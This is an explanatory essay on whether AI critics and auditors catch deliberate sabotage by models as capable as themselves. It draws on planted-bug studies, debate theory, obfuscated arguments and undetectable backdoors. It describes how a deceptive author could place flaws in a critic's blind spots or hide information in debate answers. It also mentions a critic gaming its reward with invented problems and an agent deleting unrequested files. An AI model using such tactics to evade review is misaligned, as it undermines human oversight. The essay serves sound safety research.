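# Do AI critics catch deliberate deception and sabotage by models as capable as themselves?

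## What is an AI critic, and what counts as catching a deliberate flaw?

An AI critic is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that reads a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or an answer to a question, and points out what is wrong with it. The author is the person or model that produced the work, and is now often a model. Developers use critics to train other models, to review code before it goes into a product and, increasingly, to check research. Most of the evidence that critics work well comes from honest mistakes, which are flaws the author did not intend. A planted flaw is one that a person or model puts into the work on purpose, either for a test or to do harm. Sabotage is when an author deliberately makes work fail or mislead while appearing to do it properly.

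People hand the checking to models partly because the work has become hard to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. The other reason is the quantity of work, which by 2026 looks like the more pressing one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the real gain. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) had already described review as a bottleneck, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads". That page announces a product, so some salesmanship is to be expected, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj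 and Hadfield (2026) reach a similar view from outside the companies. They argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before models write things that no expert could follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

So models do much of the reviewing. Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly every proposed change to its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI runs one on all of its own proposed changes, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The reason it gives for checking is that AI-written code may introduce severe bugs, by accident or by intention.

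### What a critic returns

A critic receives a task and an answer to it, and the form of its output varies. CriticGPT, built by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, wrote comments, each tied to a quoted passage of the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for mathematical proofs that first lists the problems it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. That score then served as the reward in training a second model to write proofs, so the second model could learn bad habits from the critic's scoring errors.

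Other critics give a verdict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that approves or denies any action a coding agent proposes outside its permitted area. Researchers who study sabotage often ask for a suspicion score instead. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), each auditor gave a probability of sabotage from 0% (definitely honest) to 100% (definitely sabotaged). Unlike an ordinary critic, which inspects a single output, an auditor is a human or AI critic that inspects a whole project or a whole model. The auditors in this experiment had the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and terminal commands.

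A critic does not have to be able to do the task itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the stronger one revised it. Helpful critiques improved the result, but misleading ones could make it worse than it would have been with no critique. This is one reason to check whether a critic's complaints are true, as well as whether it complains about the right outputs.

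### Noticing, naming and showing intent

Saying that a critic "caught" a flaw can mean that it detected something wrong, that it identified the specific flaw, or that it showed the author had put the flaw there deliberately. A critic can easily do one of these without doing all three.

A critic can notice that a proof is flawed without naming the actual flaw. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem while training a proof critic whose reward depended on how closely its score matched an expert's. The critic could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and justifying it with problems that did not exist. They added another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain,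 because the model that graded the critiques was the same one whose approval the training rewarded. But score accuracy alone would have shown no difference between the two critics.

Shenoy and colleagues require an auditor to describe a flaw precisely enough that the proposed fix would resolve it, which is a usable standard for naming a flaw. They distinguish this from repairing the work, which they did not measure. An auditor might list the correct fix among several wrong ones and have little idea which to apply.

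Intent is a different problem because the work itself may not show it. A missing safety check in a program looks the same whether the author forgot it or deliberately left it out. A contest that ran on and off between 2005 and 2015 asked programmers to write harmful programs that would pass a rigorous inspection and look like an honest mistake even if somebody found the flaw.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition of intent by Ward and colleagues that does not require looking into a mind. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its course of action over an alternative. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, a model that leaves a security hole in a program might have written the code differently if the hole would exist whatever it wrote. In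 that case, the hole was its reason for writing the code as it did. If it would have written the same code regardless, the hole was probably a by-product. Accidental misleading falls outside this definition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceptive agent must mislead while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and that researchers should be careful with the word "deception" where no experiment can establish this.

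Both conditions concern the author's reasons or knowledge, and a critic that sees only one output has very little evidence about either. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood its instructions or lost track of them. The study's automatic classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. That seems a sensible rule for counting incidents, but it also means that well-disguised sabotage would be counted as an error.

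Experimenters mostly get around the difficulty of knowing intent by planting the flaws themselves or telling a model to do so. They can then measure whether a critic notices the flaw and whether it names it. Shenoy and colleagues come closer than most to the question of intent, since they asked auditors whether a project contained *deliberate* interference and knowingly left ordinary errors in the honest projects. An auditor was wrong to conclude sabotage after finding a real bug in an honest project. One auditor made the opposite mistake, fully identifying a planted flaw but still putting the probability of sabotage below 50%.

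Identifying the flaw may be enough to correct the program under review, since the same fix works whether or not the flaw was deliberate. But if the flaw was sabotage rather than an honest mistake, there is also reason to distrust everything else the same author has produced.

### Detection, identification and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags. The identification rate is the share of planted flaws that the critic names precisely enough for someone to fix them. One output may contain several flaws, so a critic could flag every bad output and still identify only a fraction of what is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the critic wrongly flags. (Terms differ between fields. Shao and colleagues write "false positive" for the opposite error, accepting a wrong proof, and engineers usually say "recall" for the share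 of real flaws found.)

When a critic returns a suspicion score, its detection rate depends on the score chosen as the threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a critic that scores every flawed output above every sound one has an AUROC of 1.

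Suppose three flawed outputs score 90, 60 and 30, and two sound ones score 50 and 20. Pairing each flawed output with each sound one gives six pairs. The flawed output scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An alarm set at 55 would catch two of the three flawed outputs with no false alarms. Lowering it to 25 would catch all three but also flag one of the two sound ones. The AUROC measures how well the scores sort the outputs overall, but it doesn't determine where to set the alarm.

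These figures don't measure how often an alarm is right, which also depends on how common sabotage is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 outputs contain sabotage, and a critic has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The critic would flag 8 of the 10 sabotaged outputs and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so 8 of its 107 alarms, or about 7%, would be right.

| | Sabotaged | Sound | Total |
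|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Better detection hardly helps here, because even a critic that caught all 10 would be right in only about 9% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right at 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. If half of the 1,000 outputs in a test contained sabotage, a critic with 80% detection and a 10% false-positive rate would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. Tests often use roughly that mix, because experiments with rare flaws are slow and expensive. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect sabotage in half of the projects, and they calculate that at a rate of 1 in 100, only 1.6% of the human auditors' alarms would have been correct.

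Whether 7% is too low depends on the stakes. Trębacz and colleagues, in their work on code review, offer a formula for the value of raising an alarm:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a check and a false alarm each count as a loss of one unit, an alarm that is right 7% of the time is worthwhile once the harm avoided reaches about 26 units. Serious sabotage could easily do more harm than that. But people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in their deployed reviewer to keep developers' trust. For checks during training, they recommend favoring detection instead, because over-sensitivity is acceptable in a reward model. A reviewer tuned for daily use might miss planted flaws that the same model would flag on a more suspicious setting, though their figures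 don't measure this.

Detection is also hard to measure in deployment because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so companies use substitutes. Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. OpenAI counts how often authors change their code after a review comment. They did so for 46% of comments on changes written entirely by its coding model and 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures are useful for understanding everyday errors, but they are not detection rates for sabotage, and they leave out any flaw that no one discovered.

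### What "equally capable" can mean

The simplest way to get a critic as capable as the author is to use the same model for both. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are one underlying model given different tasks, so Trębacz and colleagues expect them to improve in parallel. But the same model need not be equally good at both tasks. Shao and colleagues found that when their proof writer had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separately trained critic easily found flaws. A critic's performance also depends on its tools. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, once it could see the whole codebase and run the code.

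In a looser sense, two models are equally capable if they perform at about the same level on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Shenoy and colleagues rank their AI auditors on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that models from different companies can be compared. But two models with the same score can have quite different strengths, and they may not be good at spotting subtle bugs.

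In the strictest sense, two models are equally capable if they are equally skilled at the task in question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared models by Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in four games, one of them about backdoors in code. An Elo gap predicts how often one side beats the other, so it comes close to measuring relative skill at the task, but it holds only for the game that produced it. Skill at writing and skill at criticising may also improve at different rates. The same paper recounts a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also write things that are harder to criticise. We have to measure which effect is larger when author and critic grow together.

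Studies of planted flaws differ in which of these meanings they use, and some don't fit any of them well. For example, the saboteur in the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues was a human researcher, who has no score on the Epoch index and had days or weeks to work on each project.

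## Why should a deliberate flaw be harder to catch than an honest mistake?

An honest author makes mistakes where it is weak. If it handles dates badly, its programs will have date bugs, whether or not the critic is good at finding them. A deceptive author can choose its flaw, and it has reason to choose one that the critic will probably miss. So a critic can catch a large share of honest mistakes and a much smaller share of deliberate flaws, even if both are equally serious.

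### The selection argument

Suppose flaws come in ten kinds, and a critic always catches eight of them and always misses the other two. If honest mistakes fall evenly across the ten kinds, the critic catches 80% of them. An author that knows which two kinds the critic misses will use only those, and the critic catches 0%. Most deceptive authors would know less than that. Say that half the time the author correctly identifies a kind the critic misses, and otherwise it picks a kind at random. The critic catches none of the well-chosen flaws and 80% of the random ones, so its detection rate is 40%. If the author identifies a missed kind a fraction k of the time, the detection rate is (1 − k) × 80%.

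The average of 80% is accurate, but it doesn't show how often the critic catches the kind of flaw it is worst at catching. A critic that caught each of the ten kinds 80% of the time would have the same average, and no choice among the kinds would bring its rate below 80%. A critic is vulnerable when it catches some kinds of flaw much less often than others.

In practice, honest mistakes aren't spread evenly across the kinds of flaw. When the author and the critic are the same model, they may well be weak in the same places. If half of the honest mistakes fell into the two kinds that the critic misses, it would catch only 50% of them, which would narrow the gap between its catch rates for honest and deliberate flaws. The selection argument holds as long as the author's deliberate flaws land in the critic's blind spots more often than its honest mistakes do.

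Critics do catch some kinds of flaw much less often than others. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 flawed reasoning in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban (an invented language), and checked whether they named the error that experts had marked. On seven of the eight sets, the best model named the error in 69% to 87% of cases. On the eighth, it did so in only 40%. That set contained arguments about whether a program was correct, all of which reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Human experts named the error in only 26% of those cases, so part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what the error is. Still, an average score could hide this weakness. If a test had nine ordinary flaws, caught 80% of the time, for every flaw of this kind, caught 40% of the time, the average would be 76%.

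Newer models would probably score higher. But Recchia and colleagues also warn that the errors in their sets may be distributed differently from a deceptive model's errors, and using better models doesn't remove that problem.

An older experiment shows selection on a very small scale. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered over many pairs of digits. They then had two programs debate each image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each program revealed three pixels to the network, which acted as judge.

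The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of their rules, which let players reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Nobody had told the lying program about this gap, but it could try thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, which is far more access than an author usually has to its critic.

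### The case for the critic

The same experiment also has an encouraging result for the critic. The judge was right on 88.9% of the images when an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, up from 59.4% with random pixels. The liar could search for the judge's weak spots, but the honest player could search for the pixels that exposed the lie, and on average the honest player gained more.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this zero-sum game, but they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

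There is reason to expect a critic to catch a liar, because the critic has to refute only one part of what the liar has said, while the liar has to defend all of it. Under the debate rules that Irving and colleagues propose, showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, however many other arguments the opponent made.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The critic picks one step, a call to a library (code written by somebody else), and claims that the library doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the product uses a different version from the one documented.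 A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

The mathematical version of the argument narrows the dispute in the same way. Suppose an author claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The critic asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the critic says which. The author splits that half in two, and the critic again points to the wrong part. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge just has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which roughly means every question a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an enormous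 amount of time.

This makes the critic's job easy only if several conditions hold. The two sides need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger author may lie in ways the critic cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both, which is one reason the equal-capability case matters. The judge has to be good enough to decide the final point correctly, even when the truth contradicts what the judge already believed. The evidence must also be impossible to fake, since two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the coin.

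Both sides also have to play close to their best, and training might not teach them to. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose for a while to a model that starts lying again. By analogy, a critic that has mostly seen honest mistakes might also be bad at exposing deliberate flaws, but they did not test this.

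Finally, the theorem puts no limit on how much computing the two sides can do. In the prime-counting example, the critic has to know which half is wrong, so it has to count the primes itself. That's easy below one million but may be impossible for larger ranges. The critic could then know that the author is wrong and still be unable to find the error.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the last assumption. In its version of debate, the honest side can win with a practical amount of computing even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. However, the author must write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, this means documentation complete enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. Few authors write such documentation, and much of debate's appeal was that nobody would need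 to write it.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what goes wrong when the critic has limited computing power. They had tested debate with people as judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions, and had fixed several problems with the rules. They could not fix one problem, which was that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

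Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both the author and the critic can know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. But no known method can find the factors of a number like this in a practical amount of time.

Now suppose the author claims that the number is prime and gives two reasons: it has no prime factor below some value X, and it has none above X. The critic can tell that at least one of these statements is false, but not which one, because a critic that could keep answering such questions for smaller and smaller ranges could factor the number. So it has to guess. Each guess narrows the debate to a smaller range, and before long that range almost certainly contains no factor. At that point the author's statement is true, and the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

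The critic can only reply that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct proof. Because the critic has detected a flaw without identifying it, the judge can't tell whether the complaint is justified. The judge must either accept such complaints and reject correct proofs too, or ignore them and accept the false argument.

Making the critic as capable as the author does not help it find the error, because the author doesn't know where the error is either. For the same reason, cross-examining the author may reveal nothing.

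Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look too different. A judge could learn that the proof behind a primality test is fairly easy to check, whereas factoring is hard, and could distrust any argument that depends on the absence of factors. They were more worried by the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones. They give a handful of examples and don't measure how often judges were fooled, so the evidence shows that the problem occurs outside cryptography but not how common it is.

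Honest arguments in those debates were long too. Two published examples had reached 20 to 30 claims with much of the argument still unexpanded, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to decide correctly. If a conclusion requires 30 independent claims to all be true, and a judge is 99% sure of each, the conclusion is 74% likely. At 96% per claim it is 29% likely, and very few people can reliably tell 96% from 99%.

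Checking steps at random is unlikely to find a single error in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the steps are false, then 50 checks will find a false step more than 99% of the time whenever the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only when random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it takes many errors to overturn it. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments.

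### A reply: let the critic be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and Irving returned to the problem with a method they call prover-estimator debate, where the prover is the author and the estimator is the critic. The main change is that the critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

The author splits its claim into smaller claims, and the critic gives a probability for each. The author then picks one and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues within that smaller claim, and a person judges the last and smallest one. The author earns a reward in proportion to the critic's error, but only if the author named the right direction. The rules also penalise the critic if its probabilities for the smaller claims are inconsistent with the one it gave for the larger claim.

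An author might split a false claim into ten smaller claims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The critic says that each has a 90% chance of being true, and that one of the ten is false. When the author picks one, it will probably pick a true claim, and can then say that 90% was too low. But the critic was wrong by only ten percentage points, and if the author splits that claim in the same way again, the critic's error falls to about one point. The author can keep showing that the critic's estimates are slightly too low, but it gains almost nothing by doing so, and the critic's verdict that the main claim is false still stands.

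The same tactic would let a dishonest critic reject a true claim. If all ten smaller claims were true, the critic could still rate each one 90% likely, declare the main claim false, and give up only ten points when the author objected. The method can't prevent this when every part of an argument has to hold.

It does better when the conclusion can survive some errors. Suppose the conclusion needs only six of the ten smaller claims to be true. To call the conclusion false, the critic must expect at least five of the claims to fail, so it has to give at least one of them a probability of 50% or lower. If all ten are true, the author can point to that claim and collect a large reward.

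Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the relevant property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. ρ is 10 in the example where all ten claims must hold, and 2 where six of ten are enough and all ten are true. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing what the majority found, and ρ is 4.

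Their main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the argument gets split.

- Completeness: if the author can split the problem in a stable way, and can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up, then by answering honestly it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does. This holds for most questions, with the exact share depending on how often the two conditions are met.
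- Soundness: for any strategy the author uses, there is a critic, not too much larger than the author, that holds the author's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions the author answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be made smaller by making the critic larger.

With ρ = 2 and d = 2, an honest author scores at least 0.125. An author that is right on only 60% of questions scores at most 0.075 plus the margin, so the honest author is sure to score higher if the margin is below 0.05. With ρ = 10, the two figures fall to 0.001 and 0.0006, and the margin must be below 0.0004. The critic's size grows with 1/η², so unstable arguments quickly require a much larger critic.

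The soundness half doesn't need stability. The critic can beat an unstable argument whether it is right or wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this means rejecting some correct work, because it errs on the side of safety. Mathematical proofs may be affected most, since one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. The researchers suggest having a computer check proofs line by line and keeping debate for less exact claims. In code review, the author would have to supply enough tests that the case for the program didn't depend on any one of them.

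This result partly answers Barnes and Christiano by showing that obfuscation need not be a winning strategy, which was far from obvious before. But I would be cautious about applying it to a deceptive author as capable as the critic.

The critic's size includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. That factor is 128 when q is 2 and about 11 billion when q is 10, so the critic's effort is comparable to the author's only if each split has few claims. The proof also constructs the critic using the correct answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to obtain. It shows that a good enough critic exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

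The guarantee is also an average over questions, like the 80% in the selection example. An author that answers 999 questions in 1,000 correctly and lies on the other gives up at most about a thousandth of its reward. That's fine for a developer who wants a mostly accurate model, but much less comforting if the author needs only one lie. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) pursue soundness more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by training a critic against "sneaky" authors whose goal is to fool it.

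An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, contains no experiments with language models.

Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, the author has some freedom in how it writes its answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed the 2023 form of debate, in which the author reports a probability for each step of a computation and the critic can challenge any of them. Small inaccuracies in these probabilities don't change who wins, so the author can use them to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount in each round may be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose a check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which leaves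 the author less room but gives the judge more work. Their result is a mathematical analysis of one protocol, but in other settings too, confirming that an answer is right does not rule out that the author had another purpose in writing it that way.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

In one setting, theory favors the deceptive author outright. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can leave a backdoor in it that no efficient auditor can detect.

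This doesn't settle the ordinary cases. The version of the theorem that covers any classifier assumes the auditor can only feed the model inputs and look at its outputs. The version in which the auditor sees everything, including the training data, covers only a few simple types of model, not large language models. Both versions concern flaws in the numbers that make up a trained model. Programs and research reports, by contrast, are written for people to read, and a critic can ask what each part is for.

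The theorem rules out an auditor that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. It doesn't establish how often auditors would find the flaws that people actually plant, most of which won't rely on cryptography. It also leaves open ways to protect the customer that don't depend on detecting backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly, though they think this would be considerably harder when the customer also relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

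### What holds a deceptive author back

In practice, the work still has to function, so the author has fewer flaws to choose from than the full list the selection argument assumes. A program that fails its first test will be rejected, so the flaw has to leave ordinary behavior intact. This constraint applies even to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The altered classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one on normal data, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor have to be extremely rare in that data.

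An author that wants to change a conclusion has a harder time, because everyone looks at the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues found signs that models spot flaws more easily in arguments that reach a wrong answer than in those that reach a right one. The flaws in the set on which critics did worst would therefore be of limited use to an author trying to get a false result accepted. Someone sabotaging research also has to predict what the altered experiment will show, which is difficult even for honest people.

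The parts of the work also have to agree with each other. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that one spot is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass. But grass would continue above or below the spot, and the honest player points out that it doesn't. The liar now needs another lie to protect the first. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when they tried the game, though they ran no formal experiment.

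They measured a related effect in their digit experiment. The honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could leave this open and win with any wrong digit. The difference was larger with four pixels, 85.2% against 59.7%.

Barnes and Christiano used the same idea to deal with debaters who made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. They let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under discussion. A liar then had to commit to the details early, when the opponent could attack them, or risk contradicting the copy. A critic that sees a single code change and can't question its author benefits much less from this method.

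Getting caught once can be enough to expose an author, and the risk adds up over repeated attempts. The author in the first example predicts the critic's misses half the time, so it faces a detection rate of 40%. If each attempt is independent, it has about an 8% chance of getting five flaws in a row past the critic, and less than a 1% chance of getting ten past. A second critic with different blind spots would also help. If it missed two other kinds of flaw, nothing on the list would get past both critics.

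An author that knows exactly what its critic misses can plant flaws repeatedly without risk of being caught. Repeated attempts also help the critic less if the author needs only one flaw to get through. And a critic that finds the flaw may still take it for an honest mistake.

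## How often do AI critics catch bugs that people have planted in code?

In 2024 OpenAI paid contractors to plant bugs in code and let them try each bug on a critic before submitting it. This gave the contractors a weak form of the advantage a deceptive author has when it knows what its critic misses. OpenAI used the bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4. The models are old, but the study is still useful because it tested the same critics on both the planted bugs and ChatGPT's own errors.

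### How OpenAI made the bugs

The contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a contractor takes a one-line function that makes a list of separate empty lists and rewrites it so that every entry refers to the same list, which means that changing one entry changes them all. The contractors also explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing somebody else's code.

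OpenAI asked the contractors to run a critic on the altered code three times, and to try a trickier bug if the critic found the bug every time. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

The rule is a fairly mild filter. A bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three independent tries. The chance of that is 14% for a bug the critic catches 95% of the time, and 88% for one it catches half the time. If contractors thought up equal numbers of these two kinds of bug, the critic would catch 72.5% of them all, but only 56% of the ones that pass the filter.

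After planting a bug, the contractor compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it reported problems that didn't exist, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

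When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it explained that someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique found it. Contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when the code was unaltered. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4, not people, graded that comparison.

### Two test sets, neither of them typical

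McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on planted bugs held back from training and on natural errors from ChatGPT's ordinary work. The natural errors came from answers that a human rater had already scored low, and the rater had described a clear problem in each.

Comparing the planted bugs with the natural errors can't isolate how intent affects detection, because neither set is a fair sample of honest mistakes. The contractors chose their bugs to be difficult, and those bugs were also more severe on average than the natural errors. The natural errors were easy to catch because the set included only errors that a person had already found. Human reviewers wrote complete critiques more often for the natural errors than for the planted bugs.

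In a newer benchmark, a model had more trouble finding the bugs that human reviewers had missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on past code changes and looked for known bugs among its top five findings. The model found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the change went into the product, and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards. OpenAI's natural errors all resemble the bugs that reviewers caught in time, so results on them probably overstate how well both people and critics find bugs.

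### What the critics caught

For comparison, OpenAI had other contractors review the code by hand. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took around 50 minutes per review, and could run the code. ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught even more. McAleese and colleagues show these rates in a bar chart without exact figures. They attribute the contractors' lower rate mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could have outperformed the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers.

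Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. These aren't detection rates, because contractors can prefer a critique for being clearer or more helpful. Part of the difference may come from the human reviewers, who had more trouble with planted bugs. But CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that this training taught it to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. An author that chose one of those types would have a better chance of evading the critic than the critic's score on planted bugs suggests.

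OpenAI also trained critics of several sizes. McAleese and colleagues estimate, from what they call a naive extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times more computing in pre-training (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) to catch planted bugs as well as the critic that had learned from contractors' ratings. The estimate applies only to bugs like the ones the critic had trained on.

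The critic also found problems that human raters had missed. OpenAI ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of those cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

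The 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged, so it can't be compared directly with the second raters' 6%. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, it would have found problems in 6% of the total, no more than a second rater did. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share it flagged. The result does show that reviewers who follow the critic's complaints find a serious problem about four times as often per answer they read as second raters do.

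### Catching more bugs by making more complaints

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but still many more than people.

To control this trade, they had the critic produce a range of critiques for each answer, 28 samples in all, and kept the one with the highest value of

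reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With a length bonus of 0.1 for each passage, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. A developer can adjust the bonus to make the critic criticise more or fewer passages without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

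Adding a person improved the trade-off between completeness and invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They did this mostly by removing the critic's comments, and less often added new ones.

Deleting comments removes a critic's false alarms but doesn't reveal the bugs it missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed code with planted issues. Developers who received an automated review found no more of the issues than those who worked by hand, and they found barely any that the automated review had not already listed. If that holds for newer critics, people who rely on them will often miss the flaws that the critics miss.

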